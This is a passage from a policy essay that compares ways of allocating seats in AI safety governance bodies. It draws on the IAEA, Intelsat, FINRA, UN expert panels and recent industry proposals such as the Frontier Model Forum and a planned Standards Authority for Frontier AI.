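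In 1999 the General Conference finally adopted a larger expansion, which would raise the Board from 35 members to 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected. Like any amendment, it needs acceptance by two-thirds of the member states. The Board and the General Conference must also each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that assigns every member state to an area. Arab states had sought safeguards of this kind to keep the list from placing Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group.

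By 2025, according to Mayhew, only 68 of the 120 countries needed had accepted the amendment. The target keeps rising as the IAEA gains members. At two acceptances a year, slightly more than the recent average, the remaining 52 would take 26 years even if no more countries joined. Nobody has adopted the list of areas either. Twelve members still belong to no area and can't stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan was in this position for more than three decades before the Far East group admitted it in late 2025.

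The IAEA's record shows that seats by capability can keep rival powers in one organisation, since the United States and the Soviet Union both sat on its Board throughout the Cold War. It is weaker evidence of whether those powers would accept limits on themselves. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive inspection agreements only from states without nuclear weapons, so the Board's leading members have mostly supervised other countries, whereas a council for frontier models would have to examine its leading members' own work.

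### Intelsat's weighted votes

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system, gave the United States, its strongest member, a majority of the votes. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. Members put up capital, paid for the satellite service and received a return on their investment. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that their votes depended on how much they used the system, which the founders at first estimated from international telephone traffic.

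This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. As new members joined, the founders' shares shrank in proportion, but the newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total, and the American share could not fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

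The Americans got these terms quickly because they promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system. They also took the management of Intelsat away from COMSAT, the private company the US government had set up to run it. According to Forethought, major board decisions now needed two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three members, so the United States could no longer be sure of blocking a decision alone.

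Intelsat's founding agreement set a date for renegotiation, while the IAEA's members have to assemble a new coalition each time they want to change the Board. That probably helps explain why the American share fell within a decade. But giving up votes over telephone traffic and television was also much easier than giving up control of a technology with major military uses. The Soviet Union was not a founder and set up its own, much smaller system in 1971.

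### Forethought's plan for an international AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies Intelsat's model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. The proposed project, which Forethought presents as work in progress, would build AGI as well as make it safe. That is a much broader role than a shared AI safety body's, but the proposal is unusually detailed about how to combine capability, contribution and alliance.

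The project would have nine founding members. Five would be the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission. Countries that stayed out but respected the limits would still receive a share of the profits and access to some models, while those that broke them would lose all AI-related trade.

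Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy non-voting shares. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which values to build into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

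The requirement for the founders' agreement protects the smaller members much more than the vote threshold does, because the United States would need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders. However, the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project left these non-voting shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take every major decision by itself.

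Forethought also proposes physical safeguards, because a country that hosts the computers might ignore a vote. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the finished models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a model without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

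The plan gives the United States a majority because Forethought thinks the likely alternative is that the United States develops AGI without any foreign control. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies because their leaders are less likely to seek dictatorship and would demand checks on one another. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. China is not a founder, because Forethought presumes that Washington would refuse, but China could buy shares. Forethought concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

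As with Intelsat, the first agreement would be temporary, but the members would not have to replace it until five years after AGI is developed or until 2045, whichever came first. By then the United States might have little reason to bargain. Intelsat's other members could offer traffic and ground stations, but countries whose workers and chip factories matter today might have much less to offer a government that already controls AGI. The founders would do better to agree before the project starts to reduce the American share, while the United States still needs the other members' chips.

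### Permanent places for the best testing offices

A body that only tests models could define capability as skill in testing them. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) proposed this for the network of government testing offices before its first meeting. Adan had argued a year earlier for including the Global South, and the proposal is meant to combine broad membership with a small core.

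Countries with established AI safety institutes would be core members with full voting rights. Countries at an early stage of this work would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. Companies and other organisations could be observers. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would have permanent positions in a small secretariat, and one to three other core members would join them in rotation. China could become an associate, or individual Chinese institutions could take part as observers.

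The stakes would be low, because the secretariat would organise meetings and pass on information rather than rule on models. Adan and colleagues also expected more positions to rotate as other countries built up their institutes. They did not say how far another institute would have to develop before Britain or the United States gave up a permanent place, and this is the part of the plan most likely to cause a dispute. China's place as an associate seems to rest on politics more than skill, since Adan and colleagues note that several Chinese institutions already do similar work.

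### The 2026 proposals for a US-led body

The heads of American AI companies made their own proposals in 2026. They agreed that the United States should lead but disagreed on what to do about China. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that on 13 May Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company would support a US-led global body with China as a member.

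At a private lunch during the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead told leaders that countries should cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and should exclude China. An unnamed source gave this account to CNBC, and PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) repeats it. The account fits Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies, but a country could refuse to sell chips to China and still compare safety tests with it. PYMNTS also attributes the proposal to exclude China to the technology leaders as a group, which is doubtful given what Lehane had said for OpenAI five weeks earlier.

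OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), it would set standards, analyse risks and provide the technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". This condition depends on conduct rather than alliance, so China could in principle meet it. Altman named the IAEA as one of his models, and the IAEA gave the Soviet Union, then Washington's main rival, a designated seat from the start. A forum without China would depart from that model.

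Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei's written plan as a US federal agency, similar to the aviation regulator, that could from its first day block a model's release. Altman's forum would instead certify countries and companies, and use access to models and markets to make them comply. Neither plan, as reported, sets the number of seats or votes.

American leadership may also worry the allies these plans are meant to attract. Shortly before the G7 lunch, the US government had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most powerful new models, and PYMNTS notes that Europe and Canada were already trying to depend less on American technology. An ally would want protection against another such order, and a seat on a US-led forum would provide it only if the forum's rules also limited what Washington could do alone.

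### Who writes the test of leadership

Critics of all these plans object that today's leaders would define leadership by criteria they already meet. The precedents support this objection. Intelsat counted domestic telephone calls over more than two thousand kilometres as well as international ones, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. At the IAEA, the countries that hold designated seats help to choose the next holders, and Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". A similar problem could arise among companies. Axios points out that the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups do not.

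Defenders reply that an open test, unlike a list of names, can admit newcomers. The IAEA's Statute doesn't name the most advanced countries, and China qualified when it joined. But the Board added a seat for China, so no existing designated member had to give one up. That is easy to do once or twice, but a council that never removes anyone will either become too large or stop admitting newcomers. An open test therefore needs a fixed number of seats, regularly scheduled reassessment, and judges who don't hold the seats in question.

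The choice of measure would still be difficult. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips, so it could limit how many votes its rivals earn. Scoring countries by the performance of their best model would avoid that problem, but it would reward governments for joining the race that the council is supposed to make safer. Scoring them by their skill at testing models wouldn't do this, because a country could qualify without building a frontier model. But it might leave out a country with powerful models and poor testers, which is the kind of country a safety body most needs to include.

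## The case for independent members without reserved seats

Seats allocated by region, capability or alliance all belong to states. Some writers would instead fill a shared AI safety body with individuals chosen for their competence and independence. Selectors would seek a balance of regions, disciplines and genders, but no country, region or company would own a seat. The UN's scientific panel comes close to this. When Secretary-General Guterres proposed its members in February 2026, he described them as "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to the UN transcript.

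### Why no group should own a seat

Suppose a council is deciding whether a new model from Country A is too dangerous to release, and Country A's government delegate privately thinks it is. If she says so, her ministry can replace her with someone more loyal, so she has good reason to defend the model. An independent expert who has a fixed term and takes no instructions risks less by following the evidence.

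Governments can also jointly put pressure on a text. At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, they approve summaries line by line. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, notes that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

Who appointed the tester also affects how much others can learn from a test. Suppose half the models that reach the council are safe. An independent tester passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones, so a model that passes has an 82% chance of being safe. A tester under pressure from the developer's government passes 95% of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones, so a pass from her raises the chance only from 50% to 54%. Even if she is honest, other governments may assume she isn't, because they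 can't see how she reached her verdict. In 2024 Ireland's representative objected that the tone of the interim International AI Safety Report was "excessively negative". Readers couldn't tell whether this was a scientist's opinion or a government's.

Critics also argue that reserved seats entrench the divisions they are based on. If a charter gave one seat to an American-led camp and one to a Chinese-led camp, Kazakhstan, which now belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, might have to choose between them. Bosnia and Herzegovina reserves the three places in its presidency for a Bosniak, a Serb and a Croat, so other citizens cannot stand for election to it. Bogaards notes in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism* that the European Court of Human Rights criticised this rule in 2009.

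The evidence that sharing power between groups hardens the divisions between them is mixed, however. In Northern Ireland, members of the Assembly who register as neither unionist nor nationalist don't count towards the separate majorities that a cross-community vote requires. This could put voters off parties that belong to neither side, but researchers disagree about whether it does. In the Netherlands and Austria, the old divisions of religion and class faded after the Second World War even though politicians had shared power along those lines.

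### Horowitz's criticism of power-sharing

Donald Horowitz, a political scientist at Duke University and a leading critic of Lijphart's theory, argues that group guarantees, especially vetoes, tend to paralyse a government on the questions that led to the agreement. The majority becomes impatient, but minorities hold on to their vetoes because they fear what might replace them. Foreign governments that helped negotiate the agreement often support the minorities.

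Horowitz looked at five of the most complete power-sharing systems. Greek Cypriots ended the one in Cyprus within three years. When he wrote in 2014, Northern Ireland and Burundi were in a relatively mild stalemate, and Belgium and Bosnia were in a severe one. He accepts that the arrangements in Northern Ireland and Bosnia had generally helped to keep the peace.

His alternative is to make politicians depend on votes from outside their own group. This gives them a reason to moderate their demands before an election, whereas under power-sharing they can campaign as hardliners and bargain afterwards. Nigeria, for example, requires a winning presidential candidate to have support across two-thirds of the states. In Malaysia, moderate Malay and Chinese parties formed an alliance in the 1950s and pooled their votes to defeat more extreme rivals on both sides.

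Horowitz acknowledges weaknesses in this approach. The Malay party gradually gained influence over constituency boundaries and used it to reduce the weight of Chinese votes. Such rules are also hard to introduce. Between 1980 and 2010, 78 countries had serious ethnic conflicts, but only about 20 adopted rules or customs for sharing power. Many of these arrangements never took effect or collapsed within three years. Nine lasted, and Horowitz counts four to six as reasonably successful. His count includes both kinds of system, so it doesn't show that the kind he favors works better. Nigeria adopted its rule at an unusual moment, after a civil war and years of dictatorship, when no group knew which would be the next victim. By contrast, the United States and China have a much clearer idea of which rules for an AI council would suit them.

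### Election by outsiders

Suppose an AI organisation has 50 member states, ten in each of five regions, that elect experts to its council. A rule in Horowitz's spirit could require every winner to have at least 26 votes, including at least three from each of four regions, without reserving seats for any region. A candidate supported by every state in three regions would have 30 votes and still lose, so no regional bloc could fill a seat without support from other regions.

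A simpler rule would let only states outside the candidate's region vote, but those states could choose someone the region rejects. Bosnia has had this problem with the Croat member of its presidency. Voters in one of the country's two halves, most of them Bosniaks, elect him. When they chose Željko Komšić, from a multi-ethnic party, Croat parties complained that he did not truly represent Croats.

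The Swiss canton of Bern found a way round this for the seat in its government that belongs to the French-speaking Jura. Since 1994 it has multiplied each candidate's share of the vote in the Jura by the same candidate's share in the whole canton, and taken the square root. The highest result wins. Applied to a seat for one region of the invented organisation, the rule might work like this:

| Candidate | Votes from the region's 10 states | Votes from all 50 states | Result |
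|---|---|---|---|
| The outsiders' favourite | 1 (10%) | 30 (60%) | 24% |
| The region's favourite | 5 (50%) | 5 (10%) | 22% |
| A compromise candidate | 4 (40%) | 15 (30%) | 35% |

The compromise candidate wins without coming first in either count. But Bern's rule still reserves the seat for a region, so it falls between Horowitz's approach and Lijphart's.

Horowitz himself gives a reason to doubt that such elections would change much on their own. In *A Federal Constituency for Belgium* he discusses a plan for the whole country to elect 15 members of the lower house, nine Dutch-speaking and six French-speaking. Because the plan fixed the split in advance, voters could support someone from the other group without their own group losing a seat. But he expected parties to keep campaigning to their own side, which would still decide 90% of the seats. Governments would be in a similar position,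 since an AI council would be a small part of their dealings with their neighbours. They might also trade votes in council elections for votes on posts elsewhere, and then broad support would be weak evidence that a candidate was moderate.

The prospect of re-election also conflicts with a member's independence. It gives her a continuing reason to consider other regions, but also a reason to avoid findings that annoy them. A single term would leave her freer to speak, but the election would then influence her behavior only before she took office.

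### The Carnegie and Oxford designs

Independent experts still need governments to act on what they find. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between scientific freedom and political relevance fragile. Pouget and colleagues proposed one way to achieve this balance in 2024. Morse, Trager and Lall proposed another in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), written for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative while states were negotiating the UN panel.

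Pouget and colleagues want two organisations to publish separate reports. Scientists and governments would produce the UN's report together over several years, covering a wide range of benefits and risks. Another organisation would publish a yearly report on the risks of the most advanced systems, with independent academics in editorial control. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would have little further say. Keeping the reports separate would prevent a dispute at the UN from delaying the yearly report or softening its findings.

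Finding an organisation to host the yearly report is the difficult part. Pouget and colleagues rate the OECD highly for competence, but its members are mostly rich countries, and China is unlikely to become an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental association of scientific bodies, is more independent and inclusive but has less secure funding. The network of AI safety institutes had few members and an uncertain future.

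Morse and colleagues propose a single UN body with separate levels. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write an annual report, drawing on four working groups. A council of 40 member states would sit above the committee, perhaps with three or four places for each region. Any reserved seats in the Oxford plan would therefore belong to the governments that review the report, not the experts who write it.

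The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. With all 40 states voting, a change would need 27 votes, so 14 states could protect a finding that the other 26 disliked. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent. However, the whole report would also need two-thirds approval, so 14 states could block it, or threaten to block it unless the experts softened a passage. The working groups would already have published their drafts, which limits how much a blocking group could hide.

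| | Pouget and colleagues | Morse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Two reports from separate organisations | One UN body with separate levels |
| Who writes | Scientists with governments for the UN report; independent academics for the yearly one | Experts without current ties to government or industry |
| Power of governments | Shape the UN report; at most endorse the questions for the yearly one | Approve the experts and the report; amend it by two-thirds |
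| Role of industry | Supplies data, possibly through trusted intermediaries | Has an advisory council and up to three experts in each working group |

The Carnegie design protects the yearly report better because governments don't vote on it before publication. The Oxford design gives governments more reason to accept the findings, but it also gives them a vote they could use as leverage.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI is a single body with no council of states above it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it remains unclear whether governments can filter what the Panel publishes. They also criticise its first report for presenting a smooth consensus, qualified only by the statement that "no member endorses every point", although its mandate was to record disagreements as well.

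### Who chooses the experts

If no group has a reserved seat, the people who draw up the list of candidates become very powerful. Guterres proposed about one in 65 of those who applied for the UN panel, and the General Assembly voted on his list as a whole. Electing a selection committee would leave the same problem, since somebody has to nominate its members too. A reserved seat at least makes clear who has the right to fill it.

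Selectors with thousands of applications are likely to look for prizes, citations and earlier appointments. Recognition tends to attract more recognition, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. This favours people at famous institutions, mostly in rich countries, even if no selector intends it. The number of UN panel members at American universities is consistent with this effect, although it may reflect where many of the experts work.

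Experts who serve in a personal capacity still have a nationality, an employer and funders. A government can threaten a scientist's grant or her permission to travel without giving her an instruction. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* reports that the UN panel includes Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Both companies make technology that the panel assesses.

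Morse and colleagues would bar from the expert committee anyone who currently works for a company or government, or who receives significant consulting fees from one. Former employees could still serve. A stricter rule would prevent more conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude more of the people who know how the newest models work, since the companies keep much of that information internal.

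Disclosure is an alternative to exclusion only if outsiders can see it. Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel's first report names its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without giving amounts or conditions. The report also does not include members' declarations of interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture.

### Yoshua Bengio's overlapping roles

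In *One Expert, Many Seats* (November 2026), Kahl asked who checks how one expert's appointments affect each other. His example was Yoshua Bengio, who has chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's scientific panel and chairs a group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The fund supports 60 projects, including one he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded.

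Kahl is concerned that each institution can follow its own procedures without anyone examining the roles together. An adviser who takes no part in choosing grants might still influence the priorities others use to choose them. The British government announced the board and the first call for applications on the same day, and the public record does not show whether it had consulted the board beforehand.

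Some of the questions have answers on the record. According to Kahl, the government told the House of Lords that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. The government had also announced the project and described LawZero as his foundation. In its answer to the Lords, it did not address a question about board members' declarations and recusals, but that doesn't mean there were none.

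Kahl also discusses Britain's plan in April 2025 to award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, a Canadian research institute Bengio founded. A practical reason was that the Safety Report needed researchers and writers who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. The government confirmed that officials had assessed conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but did not say whether it would publish a summary. Kahl calls all these matters "questions for the institution, not allegations against the scientist", and his account contains no evidence that Bengio acted improperly.

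The same leading institutions often supply the people for posts in this field. In another case, LawZero (2026) announced a board that includes the heads of both Mila and the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie had published its design for independent assessments more than a year earlier, so the announcement casts no doubt on that paper.

Kahl wants each institution, rather than a global supervisor of experts, to consider a person's other roles where they bear on the job it is giving them. A shared AI safety body would therefore check members' other posts and grants when it appoints them and whenever those posts or grants change, and it would publish any recusals. The body would still need these checks if it had reserved seats, because governments can nominate from the same small pool of experts, as India did for the Safety Report's advisory panel.

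## Seats for AI developers: one per company, elected, or none

AI developers have a claim to seats that most independent experts lack, because they know how the newest models behave and control access to them. But they are also competitors, and each would gain from rules that are harder on the others. The body's founders can give every developer a seat, let developers elect a few representatives, or keep them off the board and consult them another way.

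### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to giving each company a seat. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit organisation in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the member companies make up its operating board, and membership fees pay for its work. The Forum promotes good safety practices and research but doesn't regulate anyone.

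The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and have a review process that could delay or stop a release. It must also support the Forum financially for at least three years. These conditions are reasonable for a club, but they exclude any capable developer that takes little interest in safety, which is the kind of company the others have most reason to worry about.

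The Frontier Model Forum has persuaded rival companies to share some sensitive information. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged details of security vulnerabilities and of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. This is the Forum's own account, and sharing a vulnerability is a much smaller concession for a company than letting competitors vote on its next product.

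If each company gets a seat, the members may not be independent of each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, have all invested in Anthropic. If each of the six members had one vote on a binding rule, Anthropic and these three investors would hold four of the six votes.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a more powerful body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together on it. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. By 4 December, no credible report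 of a launch had appeared.

The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokerages can't simply decline to join. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new authority would have.

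The most detailed account of the plan comes from a Chinese financial news site. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would also test models itself or who could become a member, but it was already discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. If the three companies fill those posts before anyone else can join, later members will have little say over who runs the authority.

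In the first round of evaluations, the working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. These developers could come under the authority's standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear this would create a barrier to entry, because open-model developers would have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He says he accepts the need for guardrails but disputes who should write them.

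Meta is excluded from the current plan for setting standards, but it also helped stop an earlier plan that would have put a government supervisor above its rivals. According to 李, the White House drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, which left the new plan without a government supervisor. Meta cooperates on safety elsewhere, as a member of the Frontier Model Forum and a signatory of the White House accord.

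### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed in late September 2026 avoids the question of shared seats by having each company supervise itself. Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* describes it as a voluntary 308-word text and quotes David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, calling it "no substitute for hard law".

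On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories to set dates. CNA (2026) lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the company is complying with the accord.

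This arrangement appeals to companies that distrust each other, since no competitor sees their test results or votes on their products. But it also gives them little reason to trust each other. If OpenAI's committee approves a risky model, Google has no representative there to object and may not find out how the committee decided. A company that hires its own auditor can also choose a lenient one, unless someone else sets the standards for auditors, as the Standards Authority would.

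### Four designs for a board

The Standards Authority's founders can draw on several designs for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under government supervision. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed one in June. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a separate plan that Hassabis published in July. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

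Two articles cover details that these plans leave open. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) focuses on the board and its powers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, focuses more on money and on people outside the industry.

| Proposal | Seats for developers | Other seats |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Industry representatives, number not given | Independent directors, number not given |
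| Hassabis | Industry representatives, in a minority | Independent majority; government and open-source representatives |
| Thomas | Elected by the member developers; none for foreign firms | Independent governors, two or three more than the industry has |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Not specified | Reserved seats for allied governments and public-interest groups |

Thomas prefers elected seats partly because a seat for every company would make the board too large. If 12 developers qualified and each had a seat, the board would need 14 independent governors to outnumber them by two, for a total of 26. If the 12 companies instead elected six governors, eight independents would be enough and the board would have 14 members. An elected governor would also need the support of several companies, so she would have less reason to push for a rule that helped only her own company. Thomas accepts that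 the founding developers may each insist on a seat at first, but wants the law to require elections once the membership reaches a set size.

Elections can leave a minority of companies unrepresented. If each of the twelve developers could vote for six candidates, seven closed-model developers acting together could win all six seats. If each had only one vote, two open-model developers could guarantee themselves a governor by voting for the same candidate, because seven candidates can't each receive two of the twelve votes. FINRA protects its smaller members by having small, mid-size and large brokerages elect their own governors. Hassabis's seat for the open-source community would also protect a minority, but somebody would have to decide whether a company like Meta, a Chinese laboratory or a group of volunteers best represents that community.

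The most unusual part of Thomas's plan is how it fills the independent seats. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes a candidate, who needs majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, counted separately. The supervising agency can then veto the choice. On a board with six industry governors and eight independents, a candidate would need four industry votes and five independent votes. Neither group could fill the independent seats with its allies, and each new independent governor would start with some support from the companies.

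But three of the six industry governors could reject every candidate they thought too strict. They might even gain by leaving seats empty. If three independents' terms expired and their seats stayed empty, the industry would have six votes to five. A rule that governors stay until their successors take office would prevent this.

Thomas relies so heavily on the board because the president can now dismiss the heads of supervisory agencies at will. Only the board could remove one of its governors, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Industry seats are therefore part of a design meant to resist both political pressure and capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it regulates.

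Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote. Thomas argues that their staff could not get security clearance for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Excluding foreign developers would also shut out companies from friendly countries, such as Cohere. Thomas and Google both suggest reciprocity, under which countries would accept each other's safety approvals. Until such agreements exist, Cohere would be in the position Gomez complains about.

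Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments because they expect those governments to be reluctant to accept a body that American industry pays for. These seats wouldn't give foreign companies a vote, so they are compatible with Thomas's exclusion, although allied officials might need clearance too. The seats for public-interest groups have a different rationale, which is to include people affected by the decisions, as German law does by giving workers seats on the boards of large companies. Nguyen and colleagues think the public will distrust a body that examines only the dangers that worry companies and security agencies, and ignores jobs and privacy.

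They also doubt that any mixture of seats can make a regulator independent if the industry pays for all its work. They compare industry funding with the credit ratings that banks bought for their own products before the 2008 financial crisis. Their plan separates three functions. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" means, developers could pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to access to their models, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw the money or the access.

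Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would supply the outside money. Thomas would instead charge the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers, so that the budget wouldn't depend on any one developer. Several of the largest providers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also develop models, so the budget would still depend partly on developers. Legal limits on the charge would at least stop these companies from underfunding the regulator.

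### How secure is a majority of two?

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. If all 22 vote and the industry governors vote together, they need two public governors to join them to reach the 12 votes required to pass a proposal.

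Suppose that each public governor sides with the industry 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none does so on a given vote is 0.9¹², or about 28%. The chance that exactly one does is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹, or about 38%. The industry wins the remaining 34% of votes, because at least two public governors side with it.

Increasing the margin from two to three would not help. With 13 public governors, the board would have 23 members, but a majority would still be 12. The industry would still need two supporters and would have one more governor who might be persuaded, so its chance of winning would rise to 38%. With 14 public governors, it would need three supporters, and its chance would fall to 16%.

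The assumption that the governors decide independently is very unrealistic. They read the same staff papers and hear the same arguments, so whatever persuades one will probably persuade others. If all 12 always voted the same way, the industry would win only 10% of the time. In a case between these extremes, the governors might never support the industry on four votes out of five, but on the fifth, perhaps a difficult technical question, each would have an even chance of doing so. Each would still side with the industry 10% of the time overall, but the industry would win about 20% of votes, all on the technical questions, where outsiders depend most on what companies tell them.

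The industry's governors are also unlikely to vote as a bloc. If one of the ten voted against the other nine, those nine would need three public votes, and on the original assumptions they would win only 11% of the time. AI developers might split even more often, since an open-model company and a closed-model company can want opposite rules. The 34% figure shows that a narrow majority of fairly independent people can be a weak safeguard against a united industry, but it is not an estimate of how often the industry wins at FINRA.

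### Capture at FINRA

The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows the risk of letting the industry dominate. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many leading shares on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing in its duty to police the dealers, and found that the dealers had too much influence over it. The association agreed to give at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry.

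FINRA has a public majority on its board, but critics still consider it too lenient. Kahn (2026) collects several of their complaints in *A FINRA for AI?*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving brokerages more than investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting reviewed FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" and identified at least 13 that it thought should have the label, but FINRA had not applied it to any of them.

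This evidence suggests that a public majority doesn't guarantee strict regulation, but it is too weak to show that the majority makes no difference. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, and its count relies on its own reading of public records. Low fines could result from the regulator's funding or cautious staff rather than board votes. To isolate the effect of public governors, researchers would need to compare FINRA with a similar regulator that had an industry majority, or compare the same kinds of cases before and after the board changed.

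Nguyen and colleagues mention concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public representatives' conflicts of interest change over time and draw the board away from public priorities. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to this. A governor who has no ties to any developer when she joins may later advise a bank that buys most of its software from one. A ban on such ties will become harder to maintain as more businesses depend on frontier models. Thomas would widen the pool of candidates by looking for judgement and experience of challenging powerful companies, rather than the eminent scientists Hassabis has in mind.

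### The electricity industry's alternative

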